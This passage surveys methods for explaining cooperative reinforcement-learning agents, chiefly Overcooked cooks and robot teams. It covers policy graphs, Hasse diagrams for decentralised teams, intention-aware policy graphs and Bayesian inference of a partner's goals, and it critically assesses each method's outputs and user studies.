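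In Domènech i Vila and colleagues' example, the set is a single situation in which the agent holds soup and directly faces the serving counter, and the pot needs more onions. The stochastic graph gives "interact" a probability of 94.05%, down 2.31%, left 1.82%, right 1.33% and stay 0.49%. The greedy graph gives "interact" 100%. A partner can learn from either answer that the agent is about to serve the soup, but only the stochastic one shows that the agent does something else about one time in 17.

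Neither answer includes the number of recorded moments behind it. A share of 0.49% requires at least about 200 moments, so the stochastic answer has reasonable support, but the 100% could come from a single one.

If the graph has no situation close enough to the one in question, the program gives every action the same probability. This default is misleading because an agent that acts at random would get exactly the same answer. It would be better for the program to report that there are no recordings of the situation.

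### "When do you do this?"

To answer when the agent takes a given action, the program lists the nodes where that action is the most common. For "interact", the list has 159 nodes in the stochastic graph and 157 in the greedy graph.

In one of the listed situations, the soup is cooking and the agent faces the dishes with empty hands, so "interact" picks up a dish for the soup. Another situation is harder to understand. The agent's hands are again empty, but it would have to move left towards the onions and the pot, down towards the dishes, right towards the serving counter and up towards the soup. None of these is in front of the agent, so we can't tell from the description what it is interacting with. The action may have no effect, or the agent may be using something that the predicates don't describe.

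No teammate could read 159 situations during a game. The list is long partly because the question covers every use of "interact". Asking when the agent picks up a dish would give a shorter, more coherent list.

The list can also be incomplete. An agent might stay put 40% of the time in a hundred situations, but if another action is more common in each one, "stay" will have no entries. This could easily happen with waiting for a partner. It would help to include every situation where the agent took the action at least a few times, and to sort them by their share of the action's total occurrences.

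The most useful improvement would be to find the few predicates that the listed situations share. Domènech i Vila and colleagues suggested this but didn't do it. Hayes and Shah had already used the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying logical conditions. The algorithm drops a predicate if, with everything else the same, the agent takes the action whether or not that predicate is true. For example, it merges "the partner holds an onion and the agent is beside the pot" with "the partner holds an onion and the agent is not beside the pot" to give "the partner holds an onion". It also keeps the merged conditions from covering situations where the agent does something else. However, the computation can grow exponentially with the number of predicates.

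### "Why did you not do that?"

To answer a why-not question, the program starts from the situation in which the agent didn't take the action. It gathers the recorded situations that differ from it in only a few predicates, keeps those where the agent usually does take the action, and lists the differences. If it finds no such situations, it gives no explanation and suggests a wider search.

In the published example, the agent holds a dish while soup is cooking, and the question is why it didn't go up. The program answers that the agent would usually go left here, and gives one nearby situation in which it would go up:

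| Next step towards | Situation asked about | Situation where the agent goes up |
|---|---|---|
| The pot | Up | Right |
| The serving counter | Down | Right |
| The nearest soup | Left | Up |

A person can spot a likely pattern here. In both situations, the agent takes its dish towards the nearest soup. The other two differences probably appear only because the agent is standing somewhere else, but the program lists all three in the same way. (The greedy graph's answer adds a fourth difference, in the direction of the dishes, although the two situations it prints have the same value for it.)

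Domènech i Vila and colleagues acknowledge that this output is "arguably not an explanation" and that the reason for going left isn't clear at first sight. They still conclude that the graph provides useful explanations, because it shows what has to be different for the agent to take the action. They didn't test the answers on people.

The builder can check the guess about the soup against the rest of the graph. If the agent goes towards the soup whenever it carries a dish, wherever the pot is, the soup's direction is more likely to be the reason than the pot's. This would still be only a pattern in the recordings. To test whether the soup's direction is the reason, the builder would have to change one thing at a time and rerun the agent.

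The answer also depends on how many predicates the program allows to differ. The two situations above differ in three predicates, whereas the surrogate agents accept a substitute that differs in only one. With a limit of one, the program would often find nothing. A higher limit produces more answers, but also more differences that don't matter.

### An answer that includes the partner

None of these answers mentions the partner, because they come from graphs that use only the eight predicates about the agent and the kitchen. The pgeon demonstration has two predicates about the partner, but neither appears in the situation shown in Tormos and colleagues' published screenshot.

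The invented cook can show what such an answer would look like. Suppose that the pot needs one more onion and the agent's hands are empty, with the dishes to its left and the onions to its right. The recordings contain 80 such moments:

| Partner holds | Moments | Agent goes left (dishes) | Agent goes right (onions) | Agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An onion | 50 | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| A dish | 30 | 0 | 27 | 3 |

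If a question about what the agent will do doesn't mention the partner, the weighted average gives 56% for left, 34% for right and 10% for staying. These figures depend partly on the partner's behaviour. If the partner carried dishes more often, the figure for left would fall even though the agent's policy hadn't changed. If the question specifies that the partner is carrying an onion, the answer is 90% for left.

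Now suppose the partner is holding an onion and asks why the agent didn't fetch one too. The nearest situation in which the agent usually goes right differs only in what the partner holds, so the answer could be:

"The agent usually goes for a dish when you hold an onion (45 of 50 recorded moments) and for an onion when you hold a dish (27 of 30)."

Without the predicate for the partner's hands, the two rows would merge into one node where the agent most often goes left. The program would have to search further for a situation where the agent usually goes right, and might find one in which the pot is empty. It would then report the state of the pot as the difference, even though the pot has nothing to do with the choice. Leaving out the partner can therefore produce a believable wrong answer, which is worse than no answer because nobody has a reason to question it.

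### Teams with one controller

The same questions are harder to answer for a team, because an action may need several robots at once. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) adapted all three to teams of simulated robots controlled by a single policy, which receives every robot's situation and chooses all their actions together. Each node of the graph therefore describes the whole team, and each edge is labelled with a joint action.

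Simply applying Hayes and Shah's method to the team gave poor answers. In one search-and-rescue scenario, rescuing a victim takes a drone and one of two ground robots. Asked when the drone rescues the victim, the program answered that it does so when it detects the victim and the first ground robot either doesn't detect the fire or doesn't detect the obstacle. This may fit the recordings, but it leaves out the robot that has to help.

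Boggess and colleagues solved this with a relevance filter. People write down which robots and predicates matter for each task. For a question about the rescue, the program counts only moments when the drone and a ground robot attempt it together, and it ignores the fire and the obstacle. In one answer from their user study, robot III rescues the victim when it and robot I both detect the victim, or when it and robot II both do.

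The filter also makes answering much faster. The slowest answer with it, for a team of 19 warehouse robots, took just under four seconds, while "when" and "why not" questions about the larger teams hit a one-hour time limit without it.

However, the filter includes a partner only because someone has specified that the task needs one. A rule based on what the task requires would leave out the partner in "unident_s", where Carroll and colleagues' agent waited for people even though it could have made soup alone. To explain the waiting, a builder would have to choose partner predicates by how much they help predict the agent's actions.

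The filter can also distort answers to "what" questions, because the program reports the most frequent action among those marked as relevant. For a drone that detects the victim, the unfiltered answer is that it can rescue the victim, move or wait, while the filtered answer is that it will most likely rescue the victim. If nobody had marked waiting as relevant, the program would give the filtered answer even for a drone that usually waited for help. This omission could be serious for cooperative agents, since waiting is often the behaviour that puzzles people.

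Boggess and colleagues tested the answers on 116 people, who got 5.2 of 6 questions right with the filter and 2.3 without it. Their statistical test seems to have treated all 1,392 responses as independent, although each person gave 12. That exaggerates the certainty of the result but can't explain such a large gap. People evidently used the information about helpers when they had it.

### Questions about the order of tasks

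An operator may have a different plan in mind and want to know why the team doesn't follow it. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) answers questions like this, for example why robots I and II don't clear the obstacle first, leaving robot II to put out the fire alone afterwards.

The program first searches the team's graph for a sequence that fits the proposed plan. If it finds none, it runs the policy a few more times, starting from the situations that came closest to the plan. If there is still no match, it takes the first task that fails and compares situations in which the team completed that task with situations in which it didn't. It then changes the plan as little as possible to fix that failure and tries again. By the time the plan works, the program has explained every failure.

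In one example, the operator proposes that robots I and II start with the obstacle and that robot I then rescues the victim alone. The program gives two reasons why this fails: the fire has to be dealt with before the obstacle, and robot I needs robot III's help with the rescue. An explanation that covered only robot I would probably have missed the second reason.

In these answers, "cannot" means the program found no run in which the event happened. The extra search in the experiments was limited to ten runs of at most 50 steps each, so it could miss a rare exception. The answers also don't separate what the task requires from what the team habitually does. If the robots always put out the fire first because they started next to it, the program would still report that the fire had to be put out first.

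In a test with 88 people, participants got an average of 3.1 out of 4 questions right with these answers and 0.6 with answers from an adapted single-agent method. The single-agent method reported only the first failure in each plan, although half of the plans had several. In the example Boggess and colleagues show, participants needed to know about the second failure to work out the right answer. Much of the gap therefore comes from missing information, so the result is weak evidence about how well either method words its explanations.

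### Decentralised policies and Hasse diagrams

A person and a robot have no common controller, and neither do robots from different companies. Boggess's *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* therefore treats decentralised policies, where each agent has its own policy and acts on its own observations, separately.

Boggess and colleagues extended their method to such teams in their 2026 paper. They assume that the robots have no shared clock, so each robot's log gives the order of its own tasks, but not whether a task came before or after another robot's. Tasks that robots complete together appear in more than one log, so they can be used to align the logs.

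A Hasse diagram records this kind of partial order. Each node is a task, labelled with the robots that did it, and an arrow means that one task came before another. If no path of arrows connects two tasks, they could have happened in either order.

Suppose three robots finish a mission and leave these logs:

- Robot 1 checked the stairs.
- Robot 2 fought the fire, removed the obstacle and rescued the victim.
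- Robot 3 removed the obstacle and closed a gas valve.

The program builds the diagram one log at a time:

1. It creates a starting point and draws an arrow from there to "stairs".
2. From robot 2's log, it adds a chain from the start to "fire", then "obstacle", then "victim".
3. Robot 3's log begins with the obstacle, which is already in the diagram. The program adds robot 3's name to that node, which marks the task as shared, and draws an arrow to it from the start. It then adds "valve" after "obstacle".
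4. It removes any arrow that a longer path makes unnecessary. The direct arrow from the start to "obstacle" goes, because the path through "fire" already shows that order.

The result looks like this:

```
start --> stairs (1)
start --> fire (2) --> obstacle (2, 3) --> victim (2)
                       obstacle (2, 3) --> valve (3)
```

Robot 3's log has no record of the fire, but the diagram shows that the fire was out before robot 3 closed the valve. A reader given separate summaries of the three robots would have to work out this order.

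Anyone using the method in Overcooked would have to make two changes. First, they would need to give each task a distinct name, such as "second onion of the third soup", because the program gives each task name a single node and would otherwise treat both cooks placing an onion as one shared task. Second, they would need to use changes in what each cook is holding, rather than rewards, to identify completed tasks. Boggess and colleagues rely partly on the reward each robot receives, but Overcooked's rewards are shared.

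### How unordered tasks become "may"

Suppose an operator asks, "When do robots 2 and 3 remove the obstacle?" The program finds the obstacle in the diagram and checks which other tasks have a path to or from it. "Fire" leads to "obstacle", so it counts as a condition. "Stairs" has no path in either direction, so the program marks it as uncertain.

The program does this for every recorded episode and then simplifies the conditions with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm. While simplifying, it treats uncertain tasks as completed, to avoid losing a condition that might be real. The final wording uses "must" for certain conditions and "may" for uncertain ones. If every episode looked like the one above, the answers would be roughly as follows:

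| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When do robots 2 and 3 remove the obstacle? | Both robots must take part, and the fire must be out. The stairs may also need to be checked. |
| What do the robots do after removing the obstacle? | They rescue the victim and close the valve. They may also check the stairs. |
| Why don't robots 2 and 3 remove the obstacle when only the fire is out? | The stairs may need to be checked. |

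The last answer is very weak. Nothing in the logs links the stairs to the obstacle; the logs just don't show which task came first. The real reason might be that robot 3 was at the other end of the building. An operator could easily read "may" as a tentative finding about the robots and send one to check the stairs for no reason.

An explanation should also use "must" carefully. The fire came before the obstacle in every log, but that order might just be robot 2's habit rather than a requirement. More episodes help tell the two apart only if the order sometimes varies.

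Timestamps would settle some of the uncertainty. Overcooked records both cooks at every timestep, so a builder can see that the partner picked up a dish before the agent added the last onion. The builder still wouldn't know whether the agent was waiting for the dish.

### How long the answers are

Boggess and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of simulated team in which each robot sees only nearby squares. They compared it with their own adaptation of single-agent methods, which draws a separate graph for each robot and combines the answers. The table gives the largest team of each kind.

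| Task | Robots | Tasks | Nodes, Hasse diagram | Nodes, baseline | Conditions in a "when" answer, Hasse method | Conditions, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 | 9 certain, 2 uncertain | 54 |
| Food collection | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 | 13 certain, 11 uncertain | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 | 0 certain, 153 uncertain | 267 |
| Pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 | 8 certain, 3 uncertain | 20 |

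The difference between 8 and 534 nodes is less impressive than it looks, because a Hasse diagram's 8 nodes cover one episode, while the 534 nodes cover 100. A Hasse diagram has one node for each task plus the starting point, so seven tasks always give eight nodes. In search and rescue, those 100 episodes produced 100 different Hasse diagrams, which would have 800 nodes in total.

Boggess and colleagues suggest showing people the most frequent diagram, and point out that the 100 diagrams have only six different numbers of arrows. But if every diagram is different, none is the most frequent, and two diagrams with the same number of arrows can assign the work to different robots. A diagram that records one mission well may therefore be a poor guide to the next.

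Comparing the lengths of the "when" answers is fairer, since both methods used 100 episodes. In search and rescue, 11 conditions are much easier to read than 54, but still too many for someone in the middle of a task.

The warehouse answer is of no practical use because it lists 153 things that may need to happen and none that must. Boggess and colleagues attribute this to the robots working highly asynchronously. The warehouse diagrams have 20 nodes and 19 arrows, so each task has only one arrow leading to it, as one would expect if the robots mostly worked through separate lists. The deliveries may not depend on each other, but the method cannot express that. The problem also occurs with small teams. For three robots with four tasks, trained by another method, the "when" answer had two uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

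"What" questions worked better in the large warehouse, where the answer listed nine tasks that followed and eleven that might follow. For a team whose members mostly work independently, a builder could use these answers and say that no fixed order was found instead of giving a long list of "may" conditions.

### Tests with people

Boggess and colleagues also ran two small studies with people recruited through university mailing lists. In the first, 20 people answered questions about who did which task, which robots were most likely to do it, and what had to come first. For each of the three most frequent plans, they saw a table of who did what and a list of ordering rules instead of the diagrams. On average, they got 4.25 of 6 questions right with these summaries and 3.1 with the baseline's graphs.

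Although participants learned their scores before rating the two kinds of summary, they rated the new one higher only for completeness, not for understanding, satisfaction or trust. Boggess and colleagues suggest this was because people were more familiar with the baseline's flowchart layout.

The second study tested answers to individual questions with 21 people, in a scenario with four robots and four tasks. They did better with the new answers on all three kinds of question, with effect sizes of 2.16 for "when", 2.69 for "what" and 2.96 for "why not". An effect size of 2 means the average improvement was about twice the typical variation in improvement between people, which is very large for a study of this kind. The participants also rated the new answers higher on all seven measures, and the extra "may" conditions didn't slow them down.

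However, the study asked only two questions of each kind per method, and at least some of them favoured the new answers. One asked people to select every task that *could* happen after robot 2 checked the stairs. The new answer listed two tasks that would follow and one that might, but the baseline never lists tasks that might follow, so someone relying on it could read it perfectly and still get the question wrong. The study is good evidence that people can understand and use a short list of "may" conditions, but it didn't test lists anywhere near as long as the warehouse one.

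Participants in both studies answered survey questions about robots they weren't working with. In the *Minecraft* experiments, an explanation that helped people predict what the robot would do while they watched it didn't help them build faster. It is therefore still unclear whether "must" and "may" answers would help someone working alongside the robots. A partner would probably need much shorter answers, such as "Robot 3 is waiting for you to help with the obstacle."

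## Attributing intentions to the agent

The procedures in pgeon can predict what the agent will do and when, but they can't explain what an action is for. A partner who is told "the agent will go left" still doesn't know whether it is fetching a dish or getting out of the way. To address this, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues in 2024 added to the policy graph a list of purposes that a person thinks the agent might have, and a calculation of how likely the agent is to fulfil each one. They call the result an intention-aware policy graph.

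### Desires

In this method, a desire is a guess by the person asking. It consists of a set of situations, S_d, and an action, a_d, that the agent supposedly wants to perform in them. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried three desires in Overcooked, all with "interact" as the action:

- *Serve soup.* The agent holds soup and faces the serving counter.
- *Start cooking.* The agent holds an onion and faces an empty pot.
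- *Continue cooking.* The agent holds an onion and faces a pot that already contains some onions but needs more.

The builder can quickly check each guess by using the graph to look up how often the agent is in one of these situations and how often it then performs the action. In "unident_s", PPO Agent 1 never served soup. The pair still scored 758 points, so its partner must have done all the serving. A desire to serve is therefore the wrong guess for this agent.

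Desires of this kind suit actions that the agent can complete. As of 2025, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues had not yet extended the method to aims that are never complete, such as staying out of the partner's way.

### The intention value

An agent spends little time in the exact situations that a desire specifies. When it is carrying soup across the kitchen, it isn't facing the serving counter yet, but most people would already say that it intends to serve. The intention value, I_d(s), covers these earlier moments. It is the probability that the agent will fulfil desire d, starting from situation s:

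I_d(s) = Σₚ P(p) P(a_d | last situation of p).

The sum includes every path p through the graph that leads from s to a situation in S_d without fulfilling the desire on the way. P(p) is the probability of the path.

An agent can return to the same situation repeatedly, so there may be infinitely many paths. The program therefore works backwards from the desire. Suppose an agent with soup can be in two situations. In "front", it faces the serving counter and serves the soup with probability 0.9 or steps back with probability 0.1. In "back", it returns to the counter with probability 0.8 and otherwise abandons the soup.

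1. "Front" starts with 0.9, the probability of serving immediately.
2. "Back" leads to "front" with probability 0.8, so it receives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
3. "Front" leads to "back" with probability 0.1, so it receives another 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072, for a total of 0.972.
4. The program keeps passing new amounts back in this way until they are negligible, usually below 0.0001. "Front" ends up at about 0.98 and "back" at about 0.78.

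The program never passes an amount back through the act of serving. If it did, the result would be the expected number of soups the agent will serve, which can be greater than 1.

The cut-off in step 4 matters because the formula has no time limit. An agent that serves a dozen soups in a game will nearly always serve another, so an exact calculation would give serving soup an intention value close to 1 in almost every situation. The cut-off prevents this by dropping long, improbable paths. For the human-collaborating agent in "simple", the graph with both partner predicates has 2.21 bits of uncertainty per timestep, so the probability of a typical path falls below 0.0001 after about six steps. Intention values therefore describe the near future, and anyone who reports them should also report the cut-off.

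A value of 0.1 would be poor grounds for saying that the agent intends something, so the person asking chooses a commitment threshold, and the program attributes an intention only if the value reaches it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues judge the result by how often the agent has an attributed intention and by the average probability that it will fulfil one. Raising the threshold makes the attributions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

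### Three questions about one soup

In the 2025 paper's example from "simple", the human-collaborating agent is holding a dish in front of a finished soup, and its partner is to the south-west, next to the dishes.

The program answers the question "What do you intend to do?" by listing the desires whose value reaches the threshold. Here the threshold is 0.5, and the program lists serving soup, which has a value of 0.505. If that value were 0.01 lower, the agent would have no intention to serve soup.

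**How will you do it?** The program follows the graph, always choosing the recorded next step with the highest intention value:

| Action | Result | Intention value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Interact | The agent holds the soup | 0.82 |
| Right | The serving counter is one step down and to the front | 0.89 |
| Down | The agent faces the serving counter | 1.0 |
| Interact | The agent serves the soup | Fulfilled |

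**Why this action?** The program calculates how much the action changes the intention value on average:

Σ P(s′|a, s) I_d(s′) − I_d(s), summed over the next situations s′.

For "interact" the change is +0.08, so the answer is that the agent picks up the soup to serve it. If the average change is negative, the action may still be a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket, so the program also reports the chance of an improvement and its likely size. If the action doesn't help with any attributed intention, either on average or as a gamble, the program treats it as unintentional.

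None of these answers explains why the agent serves the soup only about half the time. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found the likely reason by inspecting the graph themselves: the partner may be about to take a dish too. The route in the table can't show this because it is the route the agent follows when everything goes well. A second version of the "how" procedure samples many routes, including ones where the intention value falls below the threshold, and would better suit an agent that often gives way to its partner.

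The 2024 paper describes what appears to be the same situation, using a graph without partner predicates in which the value for serving soup is 0.82. That figure averages over all the partner's possible positions, while 0.505 applies when the partner is beside the dishes. Some of the gap may come from the cut-off, since a more detailed graph spreads the probability over more paths. Even so, someone using the simpler graph would have told the partner with some confidence that the agent was about to serve, when it was about as likely to give up as to serve.

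### How often the agents had an intention

With a threshold of 0.5, PPO Agent 1 did best in "random0". It had an attributed intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with a probability of 91%. In "simple", the agents that specialised in serving had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the game, probably waiting for their partners to cook.

The 91% is the average of the intention values that reached the threshold, so it can't be below 50%. It also isn't fully independent of the attributions, because both come from the same graph. A stricter test would attribute intentions in new games and count how many the agent fulfilled. High reliability alone isn't evidence of purpose, because the agent that picks its actions at random also scored well. In a few situations, which made up less than 0.1% of its time in "simple", random moves were likely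 to fulfil a desire.

PPO Agent 1's partner in "random0" had no attributed intentions. From its side of the counter it can't reach a pot or the serving counter, so it can never fulfil any of the three desires. Yet every soup the pair served depended on the onions and dishes it passed across. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest adding desires such as putting an onion or a dish on the counter, but they didn't test these additional desires.

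Such a desire makes sense only in relation to the other cook. Putting a dish on a counter achieves nothing unless somebody picks it up, and it helps most when that person has soup ready and no dish. A careful definition would therefore require that the agent holds a dish and faces the shared counter, that a soup is ready, and that the partner has no dish. The published predicates can't express this, because none of them identifies the shared counter. Without the conditions about the soup and the partner, the program would also attribute a helpful intention to an agent that was cluttering the counter with dishes nobody needed.

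### Eighty timesteps without a dish

When its partner doesn't pass things over, the human-collaborating agent in "random0" can go a long time without any intention value reaching the threshold. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues plotted these values through one game, and one such stretch lasted from timestep 200 to 280, a fifth of the game. They recommend looking for these stretches to find missing desires or faults in the agent.

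In the moments when the agent seemed to have no purpose, both pots contained soup. The only useful thing left for the agent to do was serve it, and it needed a dish for that. Its partner, the imitation human, kept putting more onions on the counter instead of a dish, so the agent waited.

Adding desires for the agent might not have solved this. A desire to pick up a dish from the counter would also have had a low value, since there was no dish there and little chance of one arriving soon. An explanation of this stretch has to include the state of the pots and what the partner was doing: "Both soups are ready, but the agent can't serve them until you pass it a dish."

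### The same agent with two partners

The difficulty is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose that an agent in "random0" is standing beside a finished soup with empty hands, near the end of the game. If its partner passes a dish in time, the agent serves the soup with probability 0.9. One partner passes the dish with probability 0.8, and another does so with probability 0.2. The intention values are

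0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

With a threshold of 0.5, the agent counts as intending to serve soup when it plays with the helpful partner but not when it plays with the other. An auditor who compared the two reports might conclude that the agent had stopped trying to serve soup, even though its policy is the same in both cases.

Pooling the recordings doesn't help. If both partners appeared equally often and the graph didn't distinguish them, the value would be 0.45, which is too low to attribute an intention to serve even with the helpful partner. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would attribute the intention in both cases, but it would also attribute intentions wherever the agent had a 15% chance of fulfilling a desire by accident.

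Montese explains that this happens because the intention value combines how strongly the agent's choices favour a desire with how feasible the desire is. To separate the two, Montese proposes the potential intention, the highest intention value the agent could reach if it could choose all its actions until it fulfilled the desire. In the example, an agent that always did its part would succeed with probability 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the partner, so these are the potential intentions. The real agent's intention value is 90% of the potential intention with either partner.

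Montese has not yet published results, but Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, had already defined a similar measure. They wanted to distinguish deliberate collisions by self-driving cars from accidental ones. Their intention-quotient is

(actual − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where "actual" is the probability that the agent will bring about the event, and the other two are the lowest and highest probabilities that any reasonable policy could achieve. They call the difference between the highest and the lowest the scope of agency, since it measures how much the agent's choices matter. An agent that refused to serve would have a probability of 0, so the example works out as follows:

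| Measure | Helpful partner | Unhelpful partner |
|---|---|---|
| Intention value | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Potential intention | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Intention-quotient | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Scope of agency | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The quotient correctly shows that the agent hasn't changed. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also advise against drawing conclusions when the scope of agency is low. They might therefore say there was too little evidence to attribute an intention to the agent when its partner was unhelpful, which is more accurate than saying the agent had none.

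Calculating the highest probability requires knowing what would happen if the agent acted differently. Cano Córdoba and colleagues assume a complete model of the environment, but a policy graph covers only actions the agent has tried. In the soup example from "simple", the recordings contain only three of the six actions.

The calculation should also account for the agent's influence on its partner. Suppose the partner passes a dish with probability 0.8 if the agent first clears the onions off the shared counter, and with probability 0.2 if it doesn't. An agent that never clears the counter still has an intention value of 0.18, but its potential intention is now 0.8, so its quotient is only 0.18/0.8 = 0.225. Treating the partner's probability of 0.2 as fixed would ignore that the agent is partly to blame for it.

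### Missing and competing desires

In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, the car's desires included keeping in lane and letting a pedestrian cross at a crossing. At a threshold of 0.5, the car had an attributed intention 75.7% of the time and fulfilled it with a probability of 92.0%. Most of the attributed intentions were to keep in lane. The intention to let a pedestrian cross appeared only 1.0% of the time.

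In the scene described earlier, the car braked when another vehicle interrupted its lane change. The program explained that braking furthered a lane change to the left, with a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008. The obvious reason, avoiding a collision, wasn't on the list of desires. As with the cook who passes dishes across the counter, the missing desire involved somebody else. The tiny increase is a sign that the answer is wrong, but a passenger who heard only "to change lanes" would be misled. A program could avoid this by requiring a minimum increase before it names a purpose.

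An agent can also have several attributed intentions at once. In the "random0" game with the missing dish, the agent had intentions to add an onion to each pot between timesteps 40 and 70, and eventually chose one. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues think the choice was random. When a choice isn't random, explaining it requires knowing which desire takes priority.

Montese places such questions on the "ladder of intentions", a framework from the same research group that arranges the causes of an action in levels. The action is at the bottom, and above it come the policy or plan that produced it, the desires that the plan serves, and the priorities among those desires. The designer's own intentions are at the top. At each level one can ask what the choice was for and why it was expected to work. For a cook picking up soup, the questions might go like this:

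- Why pick up the soup? To carry out a plan for serving it.
- Why follow that plan? To get the soup served.
- Why serve now instead of filling the other pot? Because serving takes priority.

Intention-aware policy graphs deal mainly with how a plan serves a desire, not with priorities. The partner can be part of the explanation at any level, most obviously when explaining why the agent's choice was expected to work. For example, a plan to serve soup in "random0" works only if the other cook supplies a dish.

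### Does the agent really intend anything?

People readily attribute intentions. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment by the psychologist Fritz Heider in which people watched moving shapes and described them as having intentions, emotions and personalities. People are likely to do the same with a cook in a video game, and one could object that an intention-aware policy graph only assigns numbers to intentions the agent doesn't have.

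Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that attributing intentions to agents can be dangerous, and a related paper from the group, *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (2024), states that AI systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions because they aren't conscious. They reply that people will interpret agents this way regardless, and that doing so helps them understand and predict behaviour. They therefore propose turning the interpretations into hypotheses and testing them against many observations. They want people to judge an attribution by whether it is useful, reliable and understandable.

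This is a good answer to the worry about jumping to conclusions from a few games. Researchers can use the graph to reject a guess, as happened with PPO Agent 1's supposed desire to serve in "unident_s". But neither paper tested the explanations on people, so there is no direct evidence that the explanations are useful. The answer also doesn't show that the intention value measures anything like an intention, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

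One problem is that the intention value can't distinguish a purpose from a side effect. Suppose an agent carrying soup through a narrow corridor nearly always blocks its partner. If "block the partner" were proposed as a desire, the program would report a strong intention to block. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a test that avoids this. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Standing still with the soup wouldn't become as good as delivering it just because it also blocked the partner, so the blocking wasn't intended. However, applying this test requires knowing what the agent values and believes, which recordings don't directly show.

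Another sign of a real intention is that somebody who is blocked tries a different way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with Romeo, who would climb a wall to reach Juliet, whereas iron filings would stop at a wall between them and a magnet. The human-collaborating agent did badly on this test later in the game with the missing dish. From about timestep 300, it stood next to the serving counter holding soup and facing an onion on another counter. It didn't serve the soup, but alternated between trying to interact with the onion and turning to face a different direction. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that it had learned to keep the shared counter clear and had never met this situation. Its high intention value for serving in ordinary situations did not predict this failure.

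Another problem is that readers can easily take the answers to "How will you do it?" as the agent's own expectations. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that, in general, such expectations cannot be recovered after training from an agent's estimates of how good its actions are. If two routes lead to the same reward, the estimate is the same whichever one the agent expected to take. Their solution is to record, during training, the future situations that contributed to each estimate.

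With a cooperative agent, the two kinds of record can disagree. Suppose the agent in the dish example trained with the helpful partner and now plays with the unhelpful one. A record from training would show dishes arriving regularly, while a policy graph of the new games would show them arriving rarely. The training record better indicates what the agent learned to rely on, while the graph better predicts what will happen next.

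The same behaviour may also fit more than one combination of beliefs and goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that attributing intentions is especially uncertain when both are unknown. An agent standing idle beside a finished soup might be waiting for a dish to serve it in, or it might have learned nothing useful to do in that situation. Watching what the agent does when a dish arrives would help distinguish the two.

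Careful wording can avoid some of these problems. "With this partner, the agent will probably serve the soup" gives a teammate the same practical information as "the agent intends to serve the soup", without suggesting that the program has found a mental state. The first wording also makes clear that the prediction may not hold with a different partner.

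## Representing the partner's likely moves and intentions

The agent in "random0" could serve its soup only if the other cook was about to pass it a dish. Many choices in a shared task depend on the partner's next move, but the published partner predicates cover only what the partner is holding and where it is standing. An explanation of these choices has to refer to the partner's intentions, which don't appear in any recording.

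### Whose idea of the partner's intention?

Suppose the pot needs one more onion and both cooks have empty hands. The onions are to the left and the dishes to the right. Before its partner picks anything up, this version of the invented agent guesses which item the partner will fetch and goes for the other. The partner wants a dish, but first steps left to let the agent past. The agent takes this to mean that the partner is going for an onion, so it fetches a dish. Both cooks come back with dishes, and the pot still needs an onion.

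| | In this episode |
|---|---|
| What the partner intends | To fetch a dish |
| What the agent takes the partner to intend | To fetch an onion |
| What an observer infers from the whole recording | That the partner wanted a dish |

The cook agent tries to fetch whichever item its partner doesn't want. It fetched a dish only because it mistakenly guessed that its partner wanted the other item. The observer correctly believes that the partner wanted a dish, but that doesn't explain the agent's choice. The observer also knows how the trip ended, which the agent didn't know when it chose. Reconstructing the agent's guess therefore requires stopping the recording at the moment of the choice and using only what the agent could have seen by then.

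Even a careful reconstruction shows only what the partner's movements suggested, not whether the agent guessed what the partner intended. The earlier version of the cook, for example, made no such guess.

### Inferring an intention from a few steps

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate what the movements suggested. Suppose a partner who wants an onion steps left 80% of the time, and one who wants a dish steps left 20% of the time. Before the partner moves, both aims are equally likely. After one step left, the probability that it wants an onion is

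P(onion | left) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80.

If the partner steps left again, the calculation starts from 0.80 and 0.20 instead of 0.5 and 0.5:

(0.8 × 0.80) / (0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 0.94.

A partner who wants an onion is four times as likely to step left as one with the other aim, so each step left multiplies the odds that the partner wants an onion by four, from 1:1 to 4:1 and then 16:1. A step right would then bring the odds back to 4:1. If a counter forced the partner to step left the second time, that step would be equally likely with either aim, so the probability that the partner wants an onion should stay at 0.80.

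The starting probabilities also matter. If partners in this situation want a dish four times out of five, one step left raises the probability that the partner wants an onion to only 0.50.

A builder can estimate the 80% from recordings, by counting how often the partner stepped left from that tile on trips that ended at the onions, or calculate it from a model of how people plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) developed such a model in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, for figures moving through simple mazes. Inverse planning means working backwards from a figure's actions to the goal that would make them sensible, assuming that the figure usually, but not always, takes an efficient route. The model predicted people's judgements about the figures' goals well.

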